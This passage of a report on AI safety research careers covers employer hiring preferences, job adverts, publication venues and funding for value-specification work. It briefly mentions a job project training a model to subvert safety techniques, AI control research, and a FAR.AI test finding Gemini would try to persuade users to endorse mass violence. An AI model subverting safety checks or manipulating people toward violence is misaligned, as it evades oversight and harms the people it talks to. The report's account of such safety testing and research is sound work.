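Few experienced researchers fit only one type. The probe project suits an Iterator, while the value-conflict project needs someone closer to a Connector. But all the Connectors MATS gave as examples, including Paul Christiano, are technical researchers, so an employer could want more Connectors without wanting anyone to study values.

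### What employers told MATS

In 2024, safety teams at frontier laboratories (the companies that build the most advanced AI systems) most wanted experienced Iterators, because the teams had a large backlog of experiments. Small safety organisations also wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 staff prioritised Amplifiers. Many interviewees said they wanted about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. At that ratio, Connectors would be 2–3% of new hires.

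Employers may still have valued new ideas, since most small safety organisations form around one Connector's idea and then need people to carry it out. A reader of the study compared asking existing organisations about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector with a good new agenda may start an organisation instead of joining one, and MATS deliberately said little about that.

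The study is even weaker evidence about value specification, because MATS limited it to technical research and left out governance, policy and ethics.

MATS concluded that it should admit more Iterators, partly because they are easier to identify, train and place in jobs. It suggested that an employer could compare two Iterators by their output of papers or code, or by how fast they finished a coding test. Most interviewees thought several experts would need weeks of conversation with a strong Connector to recognise one. MATS warned that judging Connectors by short-term results would harm their development.

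MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Employers still preferred Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine experimental work. A MATS representative later said that laboratories were starting to look for a mixture of the two types, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste.

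MATS Research calls its findings "interview impressions, not a quantitative study". It selected the organisations itself and doesn't report how many were technical, so the majority could be quite small. It also hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. Interviewees in the 2024 study didn't consistently agree in their predictions about future needs.

An Iterator can make useful contributions within months, but a Connector may need years of reading and debate. If the forecast is right, a student who wants to meet the demand of late 2027 would have to start well before employers advertise for it. A student who followed current job advertisements would learn skills that employers expect AI systems to take over.

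### Why a trusted reference counts for so much

According to MATS Research, the strongest hiring signal is having worked with a candidate directly, or a calibrated reference from someone the employer trusts. This is largely because supervisors are scarce. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need little supervision, and they feel they can't risk a hiring mistake.

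A calibrated reference compares the candidate with other people. If a mentor who has supervised 20 fellows places one in the top three, an employer who has hired some of the others knows roughly what that means. Ordinary academic references are less useful because, as one complaint in the interviews goes, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

This could help the researcher on the value-conflict project, but only if the employer knows the mentor and preferably some of the mentor's earlier trainees. A moral philosopher whose former students all went into universities can't offer that comparison, however good their judgement is.

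MATS has a stake in this finding because it runs a fellowship that produces such references. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, spoke to more than 10 hiring managers and found a similar demand for independent people. Its profile of a research lead includes publications and recognised expertise. BlueDot also has a stake, because it promotes its own course as a strong signal of motivation to employers.

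### What the job postings can and can't show

Job postings provide a larger sample than interviews. An analysis of the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, covered 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026. The organisation tags each posting with the main skills required, and a posting can have several tags. Of the 645 postings at AI companies, 48.7% were tagged information security, 39.2% software engineering and 37.1% research.

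These figures suggest that AI companies need many people who aren't primarily researchers. They don't measure the companies' demand for conceptual skill, because the job board has no tag for it. A job that involves training deception probes and one that involves comparing moral principles would both be tagged "research". Of the 239 research postings at AI companies, 111 were also tagged "software engineering". The other 128 weren't necessarily conceptual, because some combined research with information security or policy, and the tags leave out secondary skills.

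The analysis also counts postings rather than hires. One posting may fill several positions, and companies fill some jobs without advertising. If laboratories tend to find philosophers through personal contacts, those hires would not appear on the board.

### What advertisements for alignment researchers request

OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that studies "intent alignment", which means training models to understand what users want, act on it within safety limits and report their own failures honestly. OpenAI distinguishes this from "broader value alignment efforts" elsewhere in the company, so the role is a clear case of narrow alignment. The company wants someone comfortable "turning ambiguous research questions into measurable experiments".

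Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* covers a wider range of subjects, including the moral status of AI systems. But its representative projects are mostly experiments and software, such as training a model to subvert safety techniques and seeing how well it succeeds. Anthropic conducts all interviews for this role in Python, a programming language. On 30 June 2026, a job board carried another, similar Anthropic advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026).

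Two other advertisements differ in how much they emphasise values. One is for an OpenAI role on the safety of AI agents. The other is an older advertisement for Anthropic's Alignment Finetuning team, which adjusts models' behaviour through further training.

| Role | Main work | Evidence the company requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment science, OpenAI | Training and testing models for honesty and for following users' intent | Experience with large models; excellent Python; a strong record in technical problem solving, such as programming or mathematics contests |
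| Alignment science, Anthropic | Experiments on supervising, testing and controlling models | Significant engineering experience; some empirical AI research; published papers are a bonus |
| Agent safety, OpenAI | Building safety measures into models' training and into agents | Strength in engineering, quantitative research or applied model research; previous safety work isn't necessary |
| Alignment finetuning, Anthropic | Finding and correcting poor judgement in models | Skill in evaluating and prompting models; "ethical judgment and knowledge" |

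The first three give a philosopher without technical experience little chance. The requirements are reasonable, since those jobs involve training models and running experiments. Anthropic doesn't insist on formal credentials, so a philosopher who had become a good engineer could apply. OpenAI's interest in contests makes more sense if it is looking for general technical skill than if it is looking for research ability.

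The finetuning role combines measurable work with questions about values. A more recent notice for the same team, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, describes a role developing training methods that give models better moral reasoning and good character. That work requires some view of what good moral reasoning is.

OpenAI has advertised comparable work. Its *Researcher, Alignment Training* role (2026), which a job board listed in May, includes defining how models should behave and teaching them to behave that way. Another role involves running experiments that let the public influence models' values, which bears directly on the question of whose values should count.

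Laboratories evidently do take on some subjects that are hard to measure. In an advertisement for alignment researchers, OpenAI mentions capabilities that are "subjective, context-dependent, and hard to measure", but it also wants evaluations that reliably measure alignment with human intent and values. Someone who can turn a question about values into an evaluation has a much better chance of getting such a job than someone who can only argue about the answer.

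### Philosophers and the documents that set a model's values

Some laboratory jobs don't fit this pattern. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) describes four prominent examples. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith work on the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Iason Gabriel leads Google DeepMind's work on AI and morality, and Henry Shevlin recently joined DeepMind. Earlier sections discussed Carlsmith's distinction between kinds of research and Gabriel's distinction between kinds of values.

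Askell's work is an especially clear example of a laboratory paying for value specification. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss Claude's constitution, a document of about 20,000 words that describes the model's values, character and ethical framework. Anthropic uses it to train Claude from both examples and rewards, so a disagreement about what the document should require is a practical question about how to train a product.

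The job still differs from the value-conflict project because a laboratory has to choose some behaviour before it releases a model, whereas an independent researcher can spend three years comparing principles and conclude that none is good enough. The deadline also gives employers something to judge. They can test whether a new passage changes the model's behaviour as intended, though the test won't show that the change was morally right.

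Shevlin's job is further from that project. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness* reports that his job title is "Philosopher", and Shevlin (2026) lists machine minds, relationships between people and AI, and human flourishing as his subjects at the company. His research on machine minds could help decide whether an AI system's interests matter, but weighing those interests against people's would require a separate theory.

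Google DeepMind has also sought a researcher to study a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* lists economics, law, education and machine consciousness among the subjects. Much of this concerns how AI will affect society, so it is stronger evidence that laboratories hire outside engineering than that they hire for value specification.

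The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that critics suspect companies of hiring philosophers for show. It also repeats OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" in designing ChatGPT's rules, but it is unclear from this claim how many had lasting jobs with influence over the result. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith told Observer that companies are hiring good people who investigate the issues and aren't just there for public relations, though he isn't a neutral judge because he used to teach Shevlin. At Anthropic, the constitution's role in training is better evidence of influence than anyone's opinion of the hires.

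Students can learn little from these careers about entry-level jobs. Baird (2026) reports in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* that Gabriel was already an academic at Oxford when a friend suggested in 2017 that he apply to DeepMind. Carlsmith had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and Shevlin came from Cambridge. A student who aims for a similar career can't expect to get the same experience from a four-month fellowship.

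### How the signals reach students

Many students learn employers' preferences through fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026. It gives no method for the estimate, and its author had been in the field for only four months. The review also reports acceptance rates below 3% for many fellowships, based on the author's unpublished research.

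With three cohorts of about 120 fellows, MATS would produce about 360 graduates in a full year, or 14–18% of the estimated total. The rest would have to come from many other programs. The number of different people is probably lower than the number of graduations, because some people complete more than one fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, another mentorship program. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide.

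Applicants find out what programs value before they start. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one person recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application:

- four hours on the general application;
- 13 hours on questions for particular streams;
- two hours on a timed coding test;
- three hours on a work test.

MATS also required two references. The coding test took less than a tenth of the logged time, but the log doesn't include practice. Higher coding scores didn't predict better ratings from MATS mentors, but students still have good reason to practise because admission and job interviews may depend on coding.

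Candidates can also prove their ability with a first-author conference paper, since the first-named author usually did most of the work. Such a paper gives an employer evidence, even without a personal connection, that the candidate can take a project from a question to a finished result. Neither of the two alignment science advertisements requires one. In the first cohort of the Anthropic Fellows Program, over 80% of fellows produced papers and more than 40% later joined Anthropic full-time, according to the company. This doesn't show that the papers led to the jobs, because Anthropic's researchers had also watched the fellows work for months.

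For many employers, much of a fellowship's value is the chance to watch people work. Employers told MATS Research that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials, while others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Trials that short would favour small experiments even more than fellowships do.

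A program can welcome work on values and still encourage students to make it measurable. OpenAI lists ethics among the priorities of its new safety fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, but is especially interested in "empirically grounded, technically strong" work.

These signals probably affect what students choose, but none of this evidence shows what they would have studied otherwise. Many may enjoy experiments. One change employers suggested to MATS Research, a structured evaluation from every fellow's mentor, could help those who would prefer to work on values. It would cover research taste, communication and independence as well as speed of execution. A philosopher whose project produced no paper could then still leave with evidence of good judgement, provided that employers trusted the mentor.

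## Where can conceptual and value-level research be published and reviewed?

A published paper lets an employer judge a researcher without knowing the researcher's mentors, so it matters where people who work on values can publish. In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals.

### How a machine-learning conference judges a paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave reviewers about five weeks to write their reviews for 2025 and authors one week to reply. Two weeks of discussion followed, and authors were due to get a decision 16 weeks after reviewers received the papers.

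The 2026 reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS list four criteria:

- quality, including "Are claims well supported (e.g., by theoretical analysis or experimental results)?"
- clarity, including whether an expert could reproduce the results from the paper;
- significance, including "Does the submission address a difficult task in a better way than previous work?"
- originality, which can come from a new insight or a new way of framing a problem as well as a new method.

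If the probe project succeeds, its researcher can answer the question about significance by giving the old and new detection rates. The value-conflict researcher might submit a paper arguing that an AI system should look for a compromise unless one group would bear most of the burden. Reviewers can check whether the argument is consistent and whether it is new. But whether they think it improves on previous work will depend partly on whether they share the researcher's judgements about the hard cases.

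Authors have a week to reply to reviews, which makes this difference larger. If a reviewer thinks the probe paper left out an important comparison, the author can often run it and report the result. The value-conflict researcher can only offer another argument to a reviewer who thinks religious minorities should have a veto over the curriculum.

Rohin Shah described a related problem in the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*. Academic reviewers usually concentrate on a paper's details because their field already agrees that the problem it addresses is important. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a piece of work makes progress at all. Shah expected them to repeat those disagreements in their reviews and say little about the details, although he finds comments on the details more useful.

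The NeurIPS guidelines allow work without experiments. Authors choose a contribution type when they submit, and reviewers of a "Theory" paper shouldn't penalise it for lacking experiments. Agent foundations papers therefore have a clear route if they contain proofs. The value-conflict paper probably has none, so it would fit better under "Concept & Feasibility", which is for ideas too large to validate in a single paper. Authors can support these ideas partly with conceptual arguments, but the bar for significance and originality is high.

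"Negative Results" is another submission type, but the result has to contradict something many people believe. A researcher's finding that their own principle failed would qualify only if the principle had been widely believed.

Measurable work on values is easier to publish. NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, which would suit a benchmark like the one Gupta and colleagues built to test whether models keep a consistent stance.

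### Position papers

Position papers argue for what people should do, rather than reporting completed research. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had a position track in 2024, and NeurIPS started one in 2025. NeurIPS told reviewers to look mainly for "a compelling position that warrants greater exposure within the machine learning community", whether or not they agreed with it. That standard is much closer to how philosophers judge each other's work. NeurIPS publishes accepted position papers in its proceedings, and their authors give talks or present posters as other authors do (NeurIPS, 2025).

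However, the track was very hard to get into. It received 657 submissions and rejected 140 without a full review. It accepted 40 of the 496 that remained after withdrawals, or about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). The main track accepted roughly a quarter of its papers that year. The organisers say the track's low rate was partly a deliberate strategy for the pilot, so it isn't evidence that the other 456 papers were bad.

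A low acceptance rate does more damage to papers that are hard to judge. In the model from the earlier selection calculation, let r be the correlation between reviewers' scores and a paper's true value. If a paper is v standard deviations better than average and the venue accepts scores above t, its chance of acceptance is

1 − Φ((t − r × v) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. For an excellent paper, with v = 2, the chances are:

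| Correlation between score and value | Venue accepts 25% | Venue accepts 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 20% |

At the more selective venue, the easily judged paper's chance of acceptance falls by a third and the other paper's by more than half. These correlations are again illustrative. Authors can resubmit a rejected paper, but at about four months per attempt, a paper with a 20% chance each time would take well over a year on average to be accepted.

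For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) plans to make the track's acceptance rates more consistent with those of its other tracks. It also plans to follow their timetable, because late decisions in 2025 made some authors miss deadlines elsewhere. Many people complained that the 2025 track was biased against technical topics. This doesn't fit the idea that machine-learning reviewers always prefer technical work, although the organisers say that some technical papers belonged in a different track.

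The value-conflict paper would still need some rewriting. Position papers generally take a broad view of machine learning as a field, so a paper about parents and a school curriculum would have to become an argument about what machine-learning researchers should do differently.

### Ethics conferences and philosophy journals

Some venues are closer to the subject. AAAI, a general AI conference, has run a special track on alignment. AIES and FAccT, conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, take work by philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. In 2024, NeurIPS hosted a workshop on pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems serve people with different values. This is almost exactly the subject of the value-conflict project.

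Workshops are good for finding collaborators but less helpful for a career. Alignment Journal, a new publication for alignment research, argues that workshops filter papers poorly and don't provide the formal publications researchers need to advance. Invited talks mostly help established researchers. For example, ICML's *Alignment is social* describes a 2025 talk on building AI agents that understand a society's norms, but newcomers can't apply to give such talks.

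Philosophers also publish on values in their own journals and books. Gabriel's 2020 paper on which values to build into AI appeared in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. Nyrup (2026) reviewed Travis LaCroix's book *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) in a leading philosophy of science journal. Other work circulates through research institutes, such as Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, which distinguishes the normative and technical sides of alignment, much as Gabriel does.

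Reviewers for philosophy journals can judge a moral argument, which several funders struggle to do. But many of these reviewers don't know the alignment literature, and traditional journals are slow. Machine-learning employers also learn less from a philosophy article, because they may not know which philosophy journals are hard to get into.

### The Alignment Forum and LessWrong

Researchers can avoid the wait by posting online. Pablo (2022) says the AI Alignment Forum officially launched in October 2018 and quotes its founders, who thought they might have started a conference or journal two decades earlier but considered an online forum the better choice. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, a larger discussion site. Other alignment researchers can read a post immediately, and comments can arrive within hours.

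Alignment Journal says that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review, and that universities generally don't reward experts for giving it.

LessWrong also has an annual review, in which users nominate older posts, write reviews and vote on them. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote. The results for posts from 2021 came out in February 2023. The delay helps readers see which ideas have lasted, but the results come too late for a new researcher who needs a job within a year.

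In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to give forum posts something closer to academic peer review. They wanted to know whether treating reviews as part of their job would improve feedback, whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, and which kinds of review were most helpful. They asked forum users to suggest posts to review, preferably with reasons. One of them wrote each review and the other two approved it. Each review summarised the post, examined its assumptions and discussed its relevance to the field.

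The first review, Shimi's *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, covered a post in which Daniel Kokotajlo described five ways to build transformative AI with 2020s techniques and about a trillion times more computing power. Shimi found the scenarios worrying and thought the post succeeded on its own terms. But he objected that its relevance depended on assuming, without argument, that so much computing power could plausibly become available soon.

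Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers but replied to Shimi that the post didn't assume this, and that he didn't believe it. He was using researcher Ajeya Cotra's framework, which first estimates how much extra computing power people would need with 2020's knowledge, and deals with projections separately. The three reviewers had read the post carefully but misunderstood the main premise of its conceptual argument, and they had said that they hadn't studied Cotra's report in full. Reading the whole report might have prevented the misunderstanding, but the review would have taken far more work.

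The second review was closer to value specification. Perret discussed a research agenda by Abram Demski that proposes "normativity" as a target for alignment, rather than, for example, learning people's values or imitating people.

The three reviewers hoped to learn enough to write guidelines for an official process. In the later discussion where Shah commented, people were still debating whether the forum should have one. Shah already gave authors private feedback, mostly on papers. He estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

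### A journal for alignment research

The organisers of ILIAD, the alignment theory conference that Wentworth admires, tried a more formal approach. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that the first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The organisers randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

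The Alignment Journal grew partly out of this experience. In *An Alignment Journal coming soon*, its managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel, said they wanted work that needs more rigorous review than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. In September 2026, the journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

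The editors' standard almost reverses the usual preference for measurable work. A paper's main claim has to matter even after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem can meet this standard, and so can "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors reject benchmark papers without review unless the papers also offer real insight. The probe project would probably not meet the standard if it reported only a higher detection rate.

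The journal plans to pay its reviewers. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. The editors consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. One reviewer of each accepted paper will also write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The journal aims to make good research legible to funders, and these summaries could help those who can't judge a conceptual paper directly.

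AI is unlikely to replace human reviewers of conceptual work soon. Alignment Journal describes a trial in which the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI-written review for less than $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, which are especially hard to judge in conceptual work.

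It is unclear how much work on values the journal will publish. When a reader asked about very abstract philosophy, a member of the team answered that the journal would need a good editor in the field. They also worried that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new technical journal, but saw no point in founding one that excluded the work that matters. The scope announced in September includes work that connects alignment to moral philosophy or social choice theory, but the journal is currently unlikely to review papers on the ethics of AI, so the value-conflict paper may or may not be in scope.

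| Venue | Time to a decision | Main readers | What the author can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track, 2025 | About 16 weeks after assignment | Machine-learning researchers | A conference paper |
| NeurIPS position track, 2025 | Later than the main track | Machine-learning researchers | A conference paper |
| Philosophy journals | Often slow | Philosophers | A journal article |
| Alignment Forum | No formal decision | Alignment researchers | A post and its comments |
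| *Proceedings of ILIAD*, first issue | Over eight months | Alignment researchers and some academics | A workshop paper |
| Alignment Journal | Eventual goal of about a month to publication | Alignment researchers and neighbouring fields | A journal article with a reviewer's summary |

AI employers probably recognise a NeurIPS paper most readily. A forum post can impress an employer or funder who knows the field well enough to read it, but it gives other employers and funders no credential to rely on. The Alignment Journal is too new to have a reputation.

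### arXiv's rule on position papers

Most machine-learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository, without waiting for reviewers. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would take survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review generally wouldn't count. The section had been receiving more of these papers than its volunteer moderators could handle, and many were written with language models.

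The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, so the probe researcher can still post results immediately. The rule mainly affects people whose work consists of argument, because a moderator may class that work as a position paper. An independent researcher without a conference acceptance loses an easy way to circulate a draft and get it cited. A philosopher can use PhilPapers, a philosophy repository, but machine-learning researchers are less likely to look there.

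The Alignment Journal requires a public preprint before it reviews a paper, so the rule could also have kept authors from getting the review they needed to post one. But the journal accepts preprints on PhilPapers and several other sites, and makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't allow.

### Do venues reject good work, or do authors avoid criticism?

The ILIAD organisers believe that conceptual and long-term alignment research lacks a good academic venue, but they had an interest in saying so because they were starting a publication for it. The Alignment Journal team's hesitation over philosophy is better evidence because it goes against that interest. The team was sympathetic to conceptual work but still considered excluding some of it to protect the journal's image. The journal later included moral philosophy, so the episode documents pressure to exclude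 such work but doesn't show that a good paper was rejected.

Alternatively, conceptual authors may avoid criticism that would improve their work. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports complaints from academics that alignment researchers reinvent old ideas, neglect earlier literature and don't engage with the strongest objections. It also reports the reverse complaint, that academics are slow and avoid the hard problems, and finds substantial truth in many of the criticisms on both sides.

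A participant in the discussion of alignment review gave four reasons why alignment researchers don't submit to peer-reviewed venues: the venues are slow, they have few experts in alignment, their reviews are often low-effort, and many alignment researchers have never learned to write papers that machine-learning conferences accept. The participant also doubted that informal feedback from colleagues was enough, arguing that criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable and takes effort to use, so researchers will ask for less of it than they need.

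*AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of AI progress, is a possible example. It appeared without going through a journal, and an outside critic later wrote a detailed critique of its modelling. The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as a reason it should have been submitted to a journal. Reviewers might have found the same problems before publication. But the forecast isn't research on values, and its publication outside a journal doesn't show an attempt to avoid criticism. The critique also shows that work outside journals can get close scrutiny if it is famous enough.

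The response to Shimi's request for posts is evidence against the idea that authors avoid criticism. Several authors suggested their own work, including one post that had never received any feedback. Another author wanted reviewers to try hard to refute several posts, and said it would be fair to reject the posts' whole framing of the problem. These authors volunteered, so they were probably more open to criticism than most. Another forum user warned that public reviews could discourage people from writing.

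Shah doubted that reviewers would catch much, and at first said they would need better judgement than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah agreed, but still doubted that they would catch much. The reply, like the earlier case for averaging several reviewers' scores, is a reason to send a paper on values to both a philosopher and a machine-learning researcher.

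The two explanations can also reinforce each other. If authors stay away because they expect poor reviews, reviewers get little practice, just as funders do when they avoid the subject. The Alignment Journal could help distinguish between the explanations by offering quick, paid reviews from people who know the subject. If conceptual researchers still submit few papers, avoidance will look more likely. This test would be weaker for value specification, since the journal is unlikely to review papers on the ethics of AI and a philosopher might stay away for that reason alone.

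## How much money and how many people go to value specification?

If funders, mentors, employers and reviewers all tend to prefer measurable work, we would expect few people to work on value specification. Checking this means counting money and people by subject. Total spending on AI safety is fairly easy to find, but dividing it by subject requires a lot of guesswork.

### Money for AI safety as a whole

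Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 and is on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
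| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new fund | None | $20 million |
| Manifund, an open grants platform | $6 million | $6 million |

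These figures add up to nearly $500 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, but many are rough estimates from public information. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, comes from doubling the growth in its reported total over the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a full-year estimate made when it had announced $130 million in grants, and its program also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic's $100 million may include causes other than AI. Some money is also counted twice because funders give through one another, though probably not enough to change the overall picture.

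Funding is growing much faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026, while Arb Research estimates that the technical field is growing by around 20% a year. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so a general lack of money is unlikely to explain a shortage of people in value specification.

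### What grant records show

Records of individual grants give more detail about what the money funds, but they are patchy. Longterm Wiki (2026), citing an earlier analysis, reports that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in recorded technical safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking. That would be about $19 million for work that is mostly easy to measure. However, Open Philanthropy says it committed $168 million that year, six times the recorded amount. The larger figure also covers security and field-building, and the records may have been incomplete, so the 68% might not hold for the rest.

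The pattern is similar at Founders Pledge, a smaller funder. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, none of them for value specification. Three are for evaluating AI models ($763,000 in total), and two are for coordination and communication on AI policy (about $402,000 in total).

The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would, when asked, try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI told Google, the company cut Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points, which is about as clear a result as a funder could want. The test depends on the value judgement that models shouldn't do this, but almost nobody disputes it, just as nobody objects to saving the vases in the toy environment described earlier.

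*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies all 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding, with about 86% of the money going to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Those categories are too broad to show how much went to work on values. SFF would be worth examining more closely because its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, includes "positive moralities" and safety specifications for AI among his priorities.

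Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants don't seem to be for value specification either. They include:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving;
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control;
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Resolution's grant is the funder's largest ever in AI safety, and it may well support a lot of theory. Arb Research lists Irving under "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder is evidently willing to quickly back work without experiments when the field is mathematics. But as Carlsmith observed, people are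 good at checking mathematics, so these grants are weak evidence of its willingness to fund moral philosophy.

### Counting people by subject

Arb Research's 2025 review is the best source on staff numbers. It estimates staff for most of the research agendas it lists in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

An agenda counts as value specification here if its success would help someone decide or state what an AI system should value or whose values it should serve. Measuring the values a model already has doesn't count, and neither does training a model on values that someone else has chosen.

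Two agendas clearly meet this rule. "Aligning to context" tries to fit AI systems into the best existing human practices and institutions, and rejects the idea that human values can be written down as goals or a utility function. "Aligning to the social contract" derives an AI system's values from rules that people could agree on even if they disagree about what makes a good life. This second agenda is close to Gabriel's search for fair principles and would suit the value-conflict project quite well.

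Adding related agendas changes the total a great deal:

| What the count includes | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| "Aligning to context" and "Aligning to the social contract" | 10–15 |
| Plus "Aligned to who?", which covers pluralistic alignment and some social choice | 15–30 |
| Plus "Aligning what?", on aligning institutions, cultures and other systems besides individual AIs | 20–40 |
| Plus "Model values", on the preferences that models already have | 50–70 |
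| Plus "Iterative alignment", which includes training models on human feedback | Over 550 |

The second row is probably the fairest count, because deciding whose values matter is part of value specification. The last two rows break the rule, but they show how much the count depends on it. Some taxonomies file training on human feedback under value learning. If that training is included, value specification is one of the largest subjects in the field, even if hardly anyone in it asks whose feedback should count.

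For comparison, Arb Research estimates that 100–200 people work on reverse-engineering neural networks, and more than 100 each on testing models' capabilities and on building safeguards around them. All its estimates add up to roughly 1,600–3,400 people. The 15–30 people in the second row are about 1% of the total at both ends of that range. Including "Model values" raises the share to 2–3%.

The number of people working on value specification seems less unusual when compared with other conceptual subjects. Eight theoretical agendas, on topics such as proofs about safety methods and how to keep an AI system willing to accept correction, have an estimated 14–73 people in total, and most have fewer than ten each. Lie and deception detection, the subject of the probe project, has only 10–50, which overlaps with the range for value specification. A general shortage of conceptual researchers would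 therefore explain the count at least as well as a shortage specific to values.

All these estimates are rough. Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the subjects. They also listed some people under more than one agenda. For example, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin appear under both agendas in the first row, so even 10–15 may be too high if the estimates count them twice.

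In a second count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 technical organisations, with 620 full-time equivalents at those still active. Only one organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, is in the "value learning" category. It has three people (0.5% of the total), compared with about 122 in interpretability and 100 in evaluations.

Much of the difference comes from sorting whole organisations instead of projects. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are under interpretability, so the company's work on Claude's character doesn't appear. Arb Research lists the AI Objectives Institute under "Aligned to who?", but the institute's 16 people are in a separate table of non-technical organisations. Arb Research also names Vincent Conitzer under that agenda, but his group of eight appears under "multi-agent alignment". Adding both groups to the original three people gives 27, close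 to the top of the 15–30 range, but this is an overestimate because both groups also work on other things.

### Work that the counts miss

The biggest gap in the count is staff at AI companies. Arb Research has no staff estimate for model constitutions or for character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. It names relevant teams, including Anthropic's Character and Model Welfare teams and OpenAI's Model Policy team, but doesn't give their sizes. If laboratories employed a hypothetical 20 people to decide what models should value, the count would rise from 15–30 to 35–50, so the missing figure matters about as much as the choice of rule. Staff who train a model to follow a finished constitution wouldn't be included, because that work isn't value specification as defined here.

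Work in philosophy departments is harder to count. Arb Research searched arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and added work by about 120 safety researchers and posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. This search could easily miss a philosopher who writes about AI and moral disagreement in a philosophy journal. ArXiv began restricting position papers a month before the review's cut-off date, so later editions could miss more of this work.

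Many more philosophers study moral disagreement without mentioning AI. Counting them would eliminate the shortage in the figures, but an engineer couldn't use most of their work to decide how a model should respond to the parents in the school curriculum example. Someone would first have to adapt it, and too few people can do that.

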